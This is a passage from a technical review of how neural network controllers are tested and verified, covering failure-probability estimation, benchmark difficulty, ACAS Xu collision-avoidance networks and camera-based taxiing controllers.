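A controller that passed all of Song and colleagues' 100 random runs could still fail in about 3% of runs. Showing that it fails less than once in a billion runs would take about three billion runs. Their Nelder–Mead search on the TD3 cruise controller took about 1.5 seconds per simulation. At that speed, three billion runs would take one computer more than 140 years.

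The bound assumes that the runs are independent and that their inputs come from the stated distribution, so it doesn't apply to guided search, which chooses each new input based on earlier scores. If those scores lead the search into a region without failures, it may use up its runs there.

For example, simulated annealing and SOAR together ran about 18,000 simulations of the PPO fuel controller without finding a violation. Mistakenly applying the formula to these simulations would suggest that the controller fails in less than 0.02% of runs. Yet Nelder–Mead found a violation in each of its 30 trials, after about seven simulations on average. Guided searches can therefore run 18,000 simulations and miss failures that another algorithm finds almost immediately. The true failure rate could still be below 0.02%, since the failing inputs may be extreme ones that rarely occur.

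Corso and colleagues write that engineers consider a system safe if they have adequately explored the possible disturbances and found no failure. For random testing, the bound gives the number of runs that is adequate for a given failure rate, but for a guided search, engineers need another argument that they have explored enough.

### Making failures common and correcting for it

*Importance sampling* can estimate small failure probabilities with far fewer runs than plain random testing. It draws inputs from a different distribution, called the proposal, in which failures are common. Each failing run then counts with the weight

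w = density of the input under the real distribution / density under the proposal

The estimate is the sum of these weights divided by the total number of runs.

Suppose a gust of wind, measured in standard deviations, follows a bell curve centred on 0, and the controller fails whenever the gust exceeds 4. The true failure probability is about 0.0000317, or one in 31,600. If we draw gusts from a bell curve centred on 4 instead, half the runs fail. A failing run with gust x has weight exp(8 − 4x), which is 0.00034 at x = 4 and 0.000045 at x = 4.5. With 1,000 runs drawn this way, the estimate has a standard error of about 7%. Plain random sampling would need about seven million runs to be as precise.

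The method can give a badly wrong estimate if the proposal misses some of the failures. Suppose gusts below −4 also make the controller fail, which doubles the true probability. A proposal centred on 4 almost never produces such a gust, so the estimate stays at 0.0000317, half the correct value. Repeating the experiment doesn't reveal the mistake, because every trial gives roughly the same wrong answer.

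Small systems are useful for developing methods that estimate how often failures occur. When a simulation takes a fraction of a second, researchers can run millions of plain random simulations and use the result as a reference value for checking a method's estimate. On a slow simulator, they often can't tell whether a consistent estimate is also correct.

### Testing the estimates on a pendulum and an aircraft

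Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer (2024) used this approach on four systems in *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals*. The smallest is a pendulum that receives a random torque disturbance at each of 20 steps and fails if it leans more than 45 degrees. Its controller is a hand-written rule. Ten million random simulations gave a failure probability of 1.96 in 100,000.

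Choosing a proposal is harder when a run contains many disturbances. Another of the systems, which keeps an F-16 from hitting the ground, has six disturbances at each of 200 steps, or 1,200 per run. Delecki and colleagues train a neural network that takes the current state as input and outputs a distribution for only the next step's disturbances, so they don't have to model all 1,200 at once. The weight of a run is then the product of the weights at its steps.

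The network learns from runs that fail or come close to failing. In each round, the algorithm simulates new runs, keeps some according to their weights, and adjusts the network to make similar disturbances more likely. Near misses matter because the first rounds may contain hardly any failures.

Delecki and colleagues compared their method with plain random sampling and two other forms of importance sampling. One is the cross-entropy method, which uses the same proposal in every state, and the other uses reinforcement learning. Each method used 50,000 simulations per trial, and the table shows the average size of its error over ten trials.

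| System | Failures per 100,000 runs | Random sampling | Cross-entropy | Reinforcement learning | State-dependent proposal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 1.96 | 81% | 53% | 47% | 6% |
| Car approaching a pedestrian | 5.90 | 28% | 22% | 41% | 9% |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 2.23 | 54% | 26% | 91% | 18% |
| F-16 ground avoidance | 6.59 | 74% | 113% | 94% | 9% |

Random sampling does badly on the pendulum because 50,000 runs contain only about one failure on average. More than a third of 50,000-run trials would contain no failures and give an estimated failure rate of zero.

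The pendulum can fall to either side, but the cross-entropy method sampled falls to only one side, the same error as with the proposal in the gust example. Its estimates were about half the reference value. They varied little from trial to trial, so they would have looked reliable without the reference value.

The reference value isn't exact either. Ten million pendulum simulations at this failure rate contain about 196 failures, which gives a standard error of about 7%. The new method's average error is about as large, at 6%, so the pendulum trial can't show how much smaller the method's true error might be. A hundred million simulations would reduce the standard error to about 2%.

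The method needs only simulated runs, so researchers could also use it on a neural network controller. The pendulum result doesn't show how well it would work on one, because a network's failures might have a more complicated pattern than falling left or right.

### When there is no reference value

In *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems*, Moss, Kochenderfer and colleagues (2023) tested a method on problems with known answers, then applied it to a neural network for aircraft. The method fits a statistical model (a Gaussian process) that predicts whether an untested input will cause a failure and how uncertain that prediction is. It selects some new tests where the model is uncertain, some near the predicted boundary between success and failure, and some from likely inputs that the model predicts will cause failures. It then calculates the failure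 probability from the model's predictions on a grid of 250,000 points.

On three mathematical test problems, the estimates were within 1% of the true probabilities after 999 tests. When Moss and colleagues fitted the same kind of model to uniformly random inputs, the errors were 26%, 17% and 5%.

They then tested a network meant to help an aircraft land itself by detecting runways in camera images. A flight simulator generated the images from the approach angle and the distance to the runway. The network failed to detect the runway in 571 of 999 tests, but the estimated failure probability was only 0.58%. The tests concentrated on inputs likely to cause failures, so the share of failed tests doesn't represent the failure rate in use.

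The runway study had no reference value against which to check its estimate. Random sampling could have provided one. At a failure rate of 0.58%, 100,000 random images should contain about 580 failures and give an estimate with a standard error of about 4% of its value. This check would have been useful because the statistical model can miss a small group of failures far from any test. Moss and colleagues say their work is supplementing the US aviation regulator's certification of an autonomous cargo aircraft. The estimate covers only missed detections, not what the aircraft would do after one.

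Moss and colleagues emphasise that the figure also depends on the assumed distribution of approaches. They assume that the approach angle follows a bell curve with a mean of 3 degrees and a standard deviation of 0.5. Under that assumption, a simpler detector that fails whenever the angle exceeds 4.5 degrees would fail in 0.13% of approaches. If the standard deviation were 0.75 degrees, the same detector would fail in 2.3%, or about 17 times as often. Records of real flights, unlike more simulations, could show which value is closer to the truth.

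## How demanding the standard tasks are

Song and colleagues object that benchmarks such as the cart-pole are simple and don't come from industry. Researchers can measure how simple a task is by finding the crudest controller that still does well on it. This measure doesn't depend on any particular learning method.

### Guessing the weights at random

Oller, Glasmachers and Cuccu (2020), in *Analyzing Reinforcement Learning Benchmarks with Random Weight Guessing*, tested untrained networks on five control tasks from Gym. They drew every weight from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. They used three tiny architectures: one with no hidden layer, which makes the controller essentially linear, one with a hidden layer of four neurons, and one with two such layers. For each task and architecture, they drew 10,000 networks and averaged each network's score over 20 runs.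 They counted a task as solved if a network's average reached a threshold based on public leaderboards.

In CartPole, a controller earns one point for every step that the pole stays up, to a maximum of 200, and the threshold for success is 195. More than 3% of the 10,000 linear networks reached it. At that rate, random guessing would take about 33 attempts on average to succeed, and 100 attempts would have a 95% chance of at least one success. Testing all 10,000 networks took about three minutes on a 32-core computer.

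The table shows the best average score among the 10,000 networks of each type.

| Task | Threshold | No hidden layer | One hidden layer | Two hidden layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 195 | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| Mountain car, continuous force | 90 | 0 | 44 | 96 |
| Mountain car, three fixed actions | −110 | −120 | −138 | −123 |
| Acrobot | −60 | −76 | −77 | −76 |
| Pendulum | −140 | −812 | −870 | −635 |

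Random guessing solved only CartPole and the continuous mountain car, but it came close on two other tasks. In the mountain car task with a fixed set of actions, the controller loses a point for every step the car takes to reach the top. The best untrained network took about 120 steps on average, ten more than the threshold for solving the task. A verification requirement can be looser than this threshold. *Equivalent and Compact Representations of Neural Network Controllers With Decision Trees* (2023) checks only whether the car reaches the top within a fixed number of steps, so an untrained network might pass.

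Oller and colleagues call CartPole trivial because a learning algorithm that succeeds on it may have done no better than guessing. They also write that even linear controllers can solve some of the tasks, and they list both mountain car tasks among those that simple networks can solve. Their results support this only partly, since no linear network reached the threshold on either mountain car task.

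A low score for random guessing is weak evidence that a task is hard. In Mountain Car, the car gets up the hill if it always pushes in the direction it is already moving, and a linear controller can express that rule. But the car's speed never exceeds 0.07 in the task's units, so with a velocity weight of 1, speed contributes at most 7% of full force. The linear networks may have failed on the continuous version because their weights were too small, rather than because the task needs a hidden layer.

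### Linear controllers for simulated walking

*Simple random search of static linear policies is competitive for reinforcement learning* (Mania, Guy and Recht, 2018) found that linear controllers can also do well on much larger systems. It used six locomotion tasks that were then standard tests for reinforcement learning, including a four-legged "ant" and a humanoid.

Their method starts with all weights at zero. It makes a small random change to the weights and runs the simulation, then makes the opposite change and runs it again. After trying several such pairs, it moves the weights in the directions that earned more reward. It also rescales the inputs and the size of each step, and can ignore the least promising directions.

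The linear controllers reached the reward threshold on all six tasks. On the ant, the fastest version of the method needed 20,800 runs on average, against 73,500 for TRPO, an established method that trained a neural network. On a two-legged walker, it needed 24,000 runs against TRPO's 14,250. The best humanoid controller achieved an average reward of 11,600, more than any result Mania and colleagues had found in the literature. During training, they removed the reward bonus for not falling over, which may explain part of the success.

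Mania and colleagues then showed that the usual way of reporting such results, which they had followed themselves, is too optimistic. They had used three random seeds (the numbers that determine a program's random choices) and picked the settings that worked best on those seeds. When they repeated the training with 100 new seeds, about 70% of attempts succeeded on five of the tasks, but only 20% on the walker. At that rate, three new seeds would all succeed less than 1% of the time. In some of the slower humanoid runs, the robot hopped on one leg, walked backwards or moved in a swirl. They also point out that researchers usually don't count tuning runs when they report how much training a method needed.

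The later paper *Solving Deep Reinforcement Learning Benchmarks with Linear Policy Networks* compares evolution strategies, which repeatedly sample new weights around the best ones so far, with three common deep learning methods. The evolution strategies solved CartPole within their first few rounds, while the deep methods needed around 200,000 time steps. But a deep method called SAC did much better than the linear controllers on the half-cheetah robot, and it was the only method to solve the Gym pendulum within 500,000 steps.

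In the same study, the deep learning methods succeeded on CartPole with larger networks but failed to find good linear controllers, although such controllers exist. This suggests that an engineer may end up with a large network because the training method works better with one, even if the task doesn't require it.

### What an unnecessary network can still test

As with the pendulum, a network can be a fair test for a validation method even if a linear rule could perform the same task. But such a study provides little evidence about tasks that need a network, or about why engineers use networks. A network trained on an easy task may compute a nearly linear function, which would be easier to enclose than the more complicated function a harder task requires. Running times measured on easy tasks could therefore underestimate those on harder ones, although none of these experiments tests this.

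The evidence for simple controllers is also limited, because the studies of random weight guessing and linear policies rely mainly on average scores. A controller with a good average score can still fail badly from some starting states.

### Persistent failures behind good averages

Cyranka, Church and Lessard (2023), in *Worrisome Properties of Neural Network Controllers and Their Symbolic Representations*, searched for such starting states in the Gym pendulum and in a cart-pole whose pole must first swing up. The Gym pendulum is a harder control problem than the ARCH competition's. With the constants given in the extended version of *Worrisome Properties*, its equation is

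θ″ = 15 sin θ + 3u

where the torque u can't exceed 2 in either direction. The motor can contribute at most 6 to the acceleration, while gravity contributes up to 15. Once the pendulum leans more than about 24 degrees from upright, the motor is too weak to lift it directly and may have to swing it back and forth to build up speed. This probably explains why random guessing did so badly.

Cyranka and colleagues compared deep networks to small networks and short formulas. They built most of the simpler controllers by imitating a deep network and then tuning the copy for a high average score. They also included a pendulum formula from earlier work by Landajuela and others.

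For each controller, the researchers used CMA-ES to search for the starting state with the largest total penalty. They called a run *persistent* if it stayed more than a chosen distance from the target state for the whole episode. If a run seemed to repeat itself, they tried to prove that it would repeat forever. The proof sets up one equation per time step and requires the last state to lead back to the first, though angles may differ by full turns. A computer then checks, with guaranteed bounds on rounding errors, that an exact solution exists close to the simulated one, which rules out rounding as the cause of the repetition.

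They also changed how the simulator calculates each step. The training simulator updates the velocity first and uses the new value to update the angle. The alternative, explicit Euler, updates the angle with the old velocity. Both methods approximate the same pendulum. The table gives average scores over 100 runs of 200 steps, and the worst scores the search found over 1,000 steps.

| Pendulum controller | Average, training simulator | Average, explicit Euler | Worst found, training simulator | Worst found, explicit Euler |
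|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landajuela formula | −150 | −703 | −874 | −5,391 |
| Network with 10 neurons | −157 | −304 | −927 | −747 |
| Deep network | −149 | −138 | −426 | −401 |

In the training simulator, the formula and the deep network have almost the same average. With explicit Euler integration, the formula does far worse because some starting states lead to endless spinning. Cyranka and colleagues proved that one such orbit repeats every 28 steps, or 1.4 seconds.

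The spinning is unlikely to be just a side effect of explicit Euler. The formula also has spinning orbits in both simulators when the time step is much shorter, which makes the approximation more accurate. At a step of 0.001 seconds, a full turn takes 1.84 seconds in one simulator and 1.87 in the other. This agreement suggests that a pendulum with continuous feedback would spin too, and that the coarse steps of the training simulator hid the problem. However, the controller updates its torque at every step, so shorter steps also mean more frequent updates, and a pendulum whose motor holds each torque for 0.05 seconds may behave differently.

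A failure that affects few starting states can easily go unnoticed in an average. The formula's worst run with explicit Euler loses about 1,080 points per 200 steps. If one start in a hundred led to a run that bad in the training simulator, the average would fall by about 9 points, no more than the standard error of an average over 100 runs. The 100 runs would also have a 37% chance of including no such start.

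By contrast, the worst score can come from a single unlikely state. One of the formulas that Cyranka and colleagues built scored −9,869.6 over 1,000 steps in the training simulator, which is 1,000 times −π², the score per step for hanging straight down without moving. Their two published formulas of this type both output zero torque in that state, so the pendulum probably hung there throughout. If it moved slightly, either formula would push in the direction of motion and the swing would grow. To judge how serious a failure is, engineers need to know both the score and how large a set of starting states leads to the failure.

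Cyranka and colleagues conclude that the simpler controllers have more persistent bad solutions. This holds for the controllers they tested, but the simpler ones were also made differently, so size may not be the cause. The simpler controllers also did not always have the lowest worst-case scores. In one cart-pole simulation, the small network's worst score was about −2.7 million, compared with −41,000 for the formula. These runs continued after the cart had left its track, which would normally end the episode. The deep network also failed badly in one simulator when the time step was halved.

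### Easy to control, hard to validate

Validating a controller is harder than finding a good one because validation has to establish how the controller behaves from every starting state in the initial set. The cart-pole shows this difference, but only if we compare results for the same version of the task.

In Gym's CartPole, the track has no friction and the controller can only push left or right with full force. In the version that Oller and colleagues used, a perfect score requires keeping the pole within 12 degrees of upright for 4 seconds. In the 2026 competition, the commands are continuous, and the cart's position and the pole's angle and angular velocity must all stay within 0.001 of zero from 8 to 10 seconds into the run.

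No Gym controller could meet the competition's requirement, because a single push when the pole is near upright changes its angular velocity by about 0.29 radians per second. We therefore can't infer from the 3% success rate for random guessing whether the competition's version is easy to control.

A short calculation suggests that it is. With x for the cart's position and θ for the pole's angle, consider the linear rule

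f = 1.1x + 1.9x′ + 16θ + 2.8θ′

where f is the controller's output in the equations given by Sasaki and colleagues. For small angles, deviations under this rule eventually shrink by a factor of about four every second. By 8 seconds, the cart and pole are well within 0.001 of their targets from any start in the initial set.

Yet CORA could verify the competition's network only for a much smaller initial set. To succeed, a tool's bounds on three variables must be within a range 0.002 wide after 400 control updates and stay there for another 100. The calculation for the linear rule doesn't need these step-by-step bounds because standard algebra shows how fast the deviations shrink.

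The difficulty of validation therefore depends on the controller, the requirement and the tool as well as the task. The two navigation networks show how much the controller can matter. For the cart-pole, researchers could separate these sources of difficulty by running a tool on the linear rule, a network trained to imitate it and the competition's network. If the tool verified only the linear rule, the networks would be the main obstacle. If it failed on all three, the strict requirement or the large number of updates would be a more likely cause.

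## Aircraft collision avoidance, one case studied by many methods

Most standard test systems began as textbook exercises, but one family of networks came from an aviation programme. Researchers have checked these networks by simulation, proof and search.

ACAS X (Airborne Collision Avoidance System X) is a family of systems that detect nearby aircraft and advise how to avoid them. ACAS Xa is for large commercial aircraft and ACAS Xu is for drones. The well-known neural networks belong to the part of ACAS Xu that advises turns. Every second, this part issues one of five advisories: "clear of conflict", which means no action, or a turn to the left or right at 1.5 degrees per second (weak) or 3 degrees per second (strong).

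Engineers work out the advisories in advance. They model an encounter as a series of decisions and chance events, score every advisory in every situation, and store the scores in a table. Seven variables describe a situation: the distance and direction to the other aircraft (the intruder), the intruder's heading, the speeds of both aircraft, the time until they lose vertical separation, and the previous advisory.

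### From a table to 45 networks

The full table needed hundreds of gigabytes. Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen (2018), in *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, started from a smaller version with five scores for each of 120 million situations, which still took over 2 GB. Modern hardware can hold that much, but certifying new aircraft computers is slow and expensive, so they wanted something that would fit on existing ones, which they estimated meant less than 120 MB.

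A single neural network needed only 2.4 MB. Its advisory differed from the table's in about 2% of situations, compared with more than 6% for decision trees of up to 100 MB. But the network took 50 times as long as the table to produce an advisory. Julian and colleagues therefore replaced it with 45 small networks, one for each combination of nine time values and five previous advisories. Only one has to run at a time, which made this design slightly faster than the table.

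The researchers then simulated 10 million encounters with sensor noise. With the table, the aircraft had a near mid-air collision, coming within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically, in 1.47 of every 10,000 encounters. The first array of small networks was about 25% worse, at 1.85. After two changes to the training data, the rate fell to 1.45. That is about 21 fewer near mid-air collisions in 10 million encounters than with the table, a difference that could easily be chance. The final networks also reversed the direction of a turn slightly more often than the table did.

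Nothing in this literature indicates that such a network ever entered service. NASA flew ACAS Xu on its Ikhana drone in 2014, but that flight probably used a table, since Julian and others published the idea of compressing the table into a network in 2016. In 2018 Julian and colleagues called neural networks in certified avionics "unprecedented" and left their verification to future work. The title of a 2022 paper on the same networks still described the system as an early prototype. A regulator's approval or the technical standard for ACAS Xu would be better evidence than research papers, which often use the product's name for the prototype.

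### What Reluplex proved

The networks that Katz and colleagues checked with Reluplex differ slightly from the ones that performed well in simulation. They have six hidden layers of 50 neurons each, while the final networks of Julian and colleagues have six layers of 45. Katz and colleagues tested ten properties, each specifying what a network should output for a certain range of inputs. In these networks, the advisory with the lowest score is the best.

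| Property | Situation | Required output | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Intruder distant and much slower | Score for "clear of conflict" at most 1,500 | Proved for 41 networks, 4 timeouts |
| 2 | As in 1 | "Clear of conflict" is not the worst advisory | Proved for 1, false for 35 |
| 3 | Intruder straight ahead and approaching | "Clear of conflict" is not the best advisory | Proved for 42 |
| 4 | Intruder straight ahead, moving away more slowly | As in 3 | Proved for 42 |
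| 5 | Intruder near, approaching from the left | Strong right | Proved for 1 |
| 6 | Intruder far enough away | "Clear of conflict" | Proved for 1 |
| 7 | Large vertical separation | No strong turn | Timeout |
| 8 | Large vertical separation, previous advisory weak left | "Clear of conflict" or weak left | False |
| 9 | Intruder near, previous advisory weak right | Strong left | Proved for 1 |
| 10 | Intruder far away | "Clear of conflict" | Proved for 1 |

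Reluplex resolved 166 of 171 queries, producing 130 proofs and 36 counterexamples. The counterexample to property 8 was probably the most useful to the engineers. It confirmed a disagreement between the network and the table already seen in simulations. Katz and colleagues said that retraining would address it.

A proof of this kind covers one output at one moment, so it may establish little about safety. Property 3, for example, applies when the aircraft are 1,500 to 1,800 feet apart and flying almost straight at each other, at speeds of at least 980 and 960 feet per second. They will meet in less than a second, and in that time a strong turn moves the aircraft sideways by about 20 feet. If they are at the same altitude, a near mid-air collision is unavoidable, even though the network satisfies property 3 by advising a turn.

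Katz and colleagues also tested whether small changes to the input could change the advisory. Around five chosen input points for one network, the advisory stayed the same for all changes of up to 0.025 in each input value. For changes of up to 0.05, it stayed the same around only three of the five. These results show how stable the advisory is near those points, but not whether it is correct.

### The same questions in 2025 and 2026

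These networks are still a standard test for tools that verify neural networks in isolation. Both *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) and *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) include the ten original properties. They apply the first four to all 45 networks and the other six to one network each, for a total of 186 test instances. Both still include Property 2, even though violations of it turned out to be acceptable.

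*MUC-G4* (2025) uses the networks to test a method for re-verifying a neural network after compression. The networks were first built as a compressed form of a table, but in this study they are the originals that get compressed.

Details of a benchmark can change from paper to paper. *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* (2026) computes bounds on the probability that a network violates property 2. It describes the property as a ban on choosing "clear of conflict" as the best advisory, whereas the original bans ranking it as the worst. Property 2 is about a distant, slow intruder, for which "clear of conflict" is normally the right advice, so a network that met the reworded requirement would order needless turns. The bounds can still be used to compare how tight different methods are, but a high probability of violating the reworded property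 would not mean that a network is dangerous.

### Working backwards from a collision

None of these checks shows whether the aircraft avoid each other. In *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, Bak and Tran (2022) tried to prove that they do, across the networks' full training range of speeds and directions.

They assumed nearly ideal conditions. Each aircraft flies at a constant speed, and the intruder flies straight. The sensors are perfect, and the aircraft with the system (the ownship) follows each advisory exactly and at once. The networks take over when the aircraft are 60,760 feet (10 nautical miles) apart.

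The tools in the ARCH competition compute forwards from the initial set. Bak and Tran started from the collisions and worked backwards:

1. They divided all possible near mid-air collisions into about 1.27 million small sets, according to position, speeds, heading, the last advisory and whether the aircraft were at the same altitude throughout.
2. For each set, they computed every state that could have led to it one second earlier. This calculation is exact, because the motion is linear while the turn rate stays constant.
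3. They rounded those earlier states to a grid and ran the networks at each grid point, to find out where the networks would really have given the advisory in question. They discarded the rest.
4. They repeated the last two steps until no earlier states were left, or until they reached a state outside the 60,760-foot range.

If every set eventually has no earlier states left, no encounter can end in a collision. If a set reaches the outer range, it gives a starting point for an encounter that ends in a collision.

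Rounding makes this practical because it reduces a network's infinitely many possible inputs to a finite number of grid points. Bak and Tran then only have to run the network, without bounding its neurons. But a proof then applies to a system that rounds its inputs, which the original doesn't do, so they replayed each suspected collision with the original networks and no rounding. If the aircraft didn't collide in the replay, they made the grid finer and searched again.

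The first search found real collisions in less than a minute. Bak and Tran describe four in detail.

- A slow ownship turns as soon as a fast intruder comes into range, but the two still pass within about 310 feet of each other.
- A fast intruder approaches a slow ownship from behind, on a path that would miss it. The networks order a long right turn that takes the ownship back into the intruder's path.
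- An ownship flying at 964 feet per second collides with an intruder that starts at a different altitude.
- An intruder flying at only 390 feet per second collides with a slower ownship after 159 seconds.

The second case is the most worrying, because the safety system causes the near collision. From the starting positions and speeds that Bak and Tran give, the aircraft would have passed about 4,250 feet apart if both had flown straight. With the advisories, they come within 254 feet.

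The last case is probably caused by how the networks receive the intruder's direction, which engineers could fix. The direction is given as an angle between −180 and 180 degrees. When the intruder passes directly behind the ownship, the angle jumps from one end of the range to the other, although the intruder has hardly moved. At that moment, the advisory switches from weak left to strong right.

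The third case is less certain. The final distance is 498.5 feet, only 1.5 feet inside the limit. Katz and colleagues list 40 seconds as one of the nine time values that determine which network to use, while Bak and Tran list 50. If 40 is correct, Bak and Tran used the wrong network for part of this encounter, and this narrow violation might disappear. The other three cases are unaffected because the aircraft stay at the same altitude and the time value is always zero.

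Random simulation would have found some of these failures. Bak and Tran simulated 150 million random encounters at equal altitude, and about 17 in every 1.5 million ended in a collision. Nearly all involved a slow ownship and a fast intruder. The fastest ownship in these collisions was flying at 452 feet per second, while the backward search found a collision with the ownship flying at 882. When the aircraft started at different altitudes, only about one in 14 batches of 1.5 million simulations contained a collision.

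### What they could prove

Bak and Tran proved that the rounded system is safe when the ownship's speed is between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second. The proof took 32 minutes. Even 1,000 feet per second (about 305 metres per second) is faster than an airliner cruises, so the result covers few drones, if any. Bak and Tran also proved the rounded system safe for one pair of slower speeds, 200 and 185 feet per second.

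Both proofs check for collisions only once a second. Two aircraft that meet head-on at 1,000 feet per second each can cross the 1,000-foot-wide danger zone in half a second, so a collision could fall between two checks. Bak and Tran say they could extend the method to continuous time.

The proofs apply only under favourable assumptions, such as perfect sensors and an intruder that flies straight. These assumptions make the counterexamples more convincing, because if the networks still steer into a collision, neither sensor noise nor an unpredictable intruder can be the cause.

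Even so, the counterexamples concern the networks, not the complete ACAS Xu system. According to Julian and colleagues, the complete system weighs several estimates of where the intruder might be and adjusts the scores before it picks an advisory, whereas Bak and Tran take the advisory directly from the networks. The extra steps might prevent some of the collisions or cause others, which an engineer could check by replaying the four encounters in the complete system.

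### Why the proofs and the collisions are both correct

Reluplex's property 6 and the second collision seem to contradict each other. Both concern the network used at equal altitude after a "clear of conflict" advisory. Reluplex proved property 6, which requires this network to output "clear of conflict" whenever the intruder is far enough away. Yet in Bak and Tran's encounter, the same network outputs a right turn when the intruder is still 54,540 feet away.

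The formal definition of property 6 explains this. It covers distances from 12,000 to 62,000 feet and all the speeds in the encounter, but only intruders whose heading is within about 0.3 degrees of exactly opposite to the ownship's. In the collision, the headings differ by 17 degrees. The proof and the counterexample are both correct, but the property's description in words covers far more cases than the proof does.

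Better properties would help, but each would still cover a single advisory rather than a whole encounter. In the same collision, the networks issue more than 50 turn advisories in a row. A weak turn lasting one second changes the heading by 1.5 degrees and is harmless. Whether the whole sequence is dangerous depends on how the aircraft move, which network-only properties leave out. Katz and colleagues did not claim that the aircraft stay apart. They suggested combining their method with earlier work on the ACAS X tables to check whether following the advisories avoids collisions.

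### How the pilot decides the verdict

VerticalCAS, the collision avoidance problem in the ARCH competition, is a simplified relative of ACAS X. It advises climbs and descents once a second, using one network for each of the nine possible previous advisories. A human pilot may not follow an advisory as promptly as a drone's autopilot, so the problem lets the pilot choose between several accelerations after each one. For an ordinary instruction to climb or to stop descending, the options are g/4, 7g/24 and g/3, where g is 32.2 feet per second squared.

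At the start, the ownship is 129 to 133 feet above the intruder and descending at one of four speeds. It must be more than 100 feet above or below the intruder at each of the next ten seconds. Sasaki and colleagues report the same verdicts from CORA and CROWN-Reach. Both tools tested the middle acceleration and the worst one, which brings the aircraft closest together. JuliaReach tested only the middle acceleration, and its verdicts matched.

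A simple calculation reproduces these verdicts without any network. Suppose that the advisory to climb comes immediately and the pilot keeps accelerating upwards at a constant rate a. From a starting separation of 129 feet and a descent speed of v, the separation after k seconds is

129 − vk + ½ak²

The table gives the smallest separation at any whole second, in feet, next to the verdicts from the competition.

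| Starting descent speed (ft/s) | a = g/4 | a = 7g/24 | a = g/3 | Verdict, worst pilot | Verdict, middle pilot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19.5 | 106 | 109 | 111 | Verified | Verified |
| 22.5 | 98 | 103 | 105 | Falsified | Verified |
| 25.5 | 89 | 95 | 99.5 | Falsified | Falsified |
| 28.5 | 79 | 86 | 92 | Falsified | Falsified |

At 22.5 feet per second, the safety result depends only on how firmly the pilot responds. The two pilots' accelerations differ by g/24, or about 1.3 feet per second squared. Summarizing either result as "the network is safe" would be misleading without stating which pilot was assumed.

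At the two highest descent speeds, no controller could meet the requirement with these accelerations. From the closest starts, the ownship comes within 100 feet of the intruder's altitude even if the network immediately orders the strongest climb. Those four "falsified" verdicts are therefore not evidence against the network. The "verified" verdict at 22.5 feet per second shows that the network responds immediately, at least from the closest starts, because waiting even one second would reduce the separation to less than 90 feet.

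Even the worst-pilot proof is narrower than the original requirement, because a single fixed rule doesn't cover a pilot who climbs hard at first and gently later. That pilot may receive different advisories from one who always climbs gently.

The aircraft start 25 seconds from losing horizontal separation, and the check ends with 15 seconds left. "Falsified" therefore means that the aircraft are at similar altitudes while still well apart horizontally. This isn't a near mid-air collision, and they may still have time to recover. Because the check ends before the aircraft pass, "verified" doesn't guarantee that they will be at different altitudes when they do.

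The benchmark description almost certainly contains a unit error. It defines one advisory as a climb of at least 1,500 feet per second, which is faster than sound. Pilots normally measure climb in feet per minute, and 1,500 feet per minute is a reasonable 25 feet per second. The pilot stops accelerating once the climb rate complies with the advisory, so if a tool used 1,500 feet per second, its pilot would keep accelerating for the whole run. This probably doesn't affect the eight verdicts, because the closest approach comes within the first four seconds, before the ownship is climbing at 25 feet per second. In a longer check, the error could make the aircraft separate much faster than they really would.

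### Testing ACAS X itself

Lee and others tested a prototype of ACAS X itself. Their method, adaptive stress testing, searches for the most likely way a simulated encounter can end in a near mid-air collision. The search controls the chance events in the simulator, such as the aircraft's manoeuvres, and earns more reward for causing a near mid-air collision and for using likely events to do so. Like other black-box searches, it works on a large table as well as on a neural network.

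Unlike Bak and Tran's search, this approach considers how likely a failure is. Their second collision needs an ownship flying at 114 feet per second and an intruder approaching from behind at 1,100, close to the speed of sound. That collision disproves a claim that the networks are always safe, but it may almost never happen. A development team has to decide which failures to repair first, and the most likely ones are an obvious place to start.

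Lee and others also compared ACAS X with TCAS, the system already mandatory on large airliners, by searching for encounters in which only ACAS X fails. This comparison is closer to the decision an aviation authority faces, which is whether the new system is safer than the old one. A single counterexample to either system doesn't answer that question, because no system can prevent every collision. A fast enough intruder that manoeuvres badly can always hit a slower aircraft.

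## Controllers with cameras or lidar and trials on real vehicles

Most of the networks discussed so far receive exact numbers, such as an angle or a distance. A network that controls a vehicle using a camera or lidar (a sensor that measures distances with laser beams) receives pixels or measured ranges instead. The plant's equations predict where the vehicle will be, but not what its camera will record there, which also depends on the light, the weather and marks on the ground. To check the closed loop, researchers have to add a *sensor model*, which maps each state to the readings the sensor could produce there. Any proof then depends on both the sensor model and the plant model.

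Checking a controller on every possible image is impractical. Dividing two state variables into 128 intervals each gives 16,384 cells, but dividing the brightness of 128 pixels into only two levels gives about 3 × 10³⁸ combinations. Almost none of these resemble images a camera would produce, so the controller doesn't need to behave well on them.

### A generated runway

Several studies use TaxiNet, a Boeing network that estimates an aircraft's position on a runway from a camera on the right wing. Sydney Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021) verified a small network for this task in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*. They simulated a Cessna 208B taxiing at 5 m/s. Guy Katz, who led the work on Reluplex, is a different researcher.

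The network doesn't choose the steering angle itself. It estimates the aircraft's distance p from the centreline in metres and its heading error θ in degrees. A fixed rule then sets the steering angle, in degrees, to

φ = −0.74p − 0.44θ

The aircraft moves sideways at 5 sin θ metres per second and turns at tan φ radians per second. With exact estimates and continuous steering, an aircraft that starts 10 metres from the centreline and parallel to it would be about 0.3 metres away after 16 seconds. The steering is therefore easy, and the difficulty is in getting accurate estimates from the camera.

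Katz and colleagues replaced the camera with a network that draws runway images:

1. They rendered 10,000 images in the flight simulator X-Plane 11, at random positions and headings along a 200-metre stretch of one runway, and reduced each to 8 × 16 grey pixels.
2. They trained a generator that takes p, θ and two extra numbers and returns an image. A second network tries to tell generated images from rendered ones, and the generator learns to fool it. The extra numbers stand for whatever else varies, such as whether a dash of the centreline is in view.
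3. Verification tools couldn't handle this generator's architecture, so they trained a plain ReLU network with four hidden layers of 256 neurons to reproduce its images.
4. They connected this network's output to the input of the taxiing network. The combined network has four inputs instead of 128.

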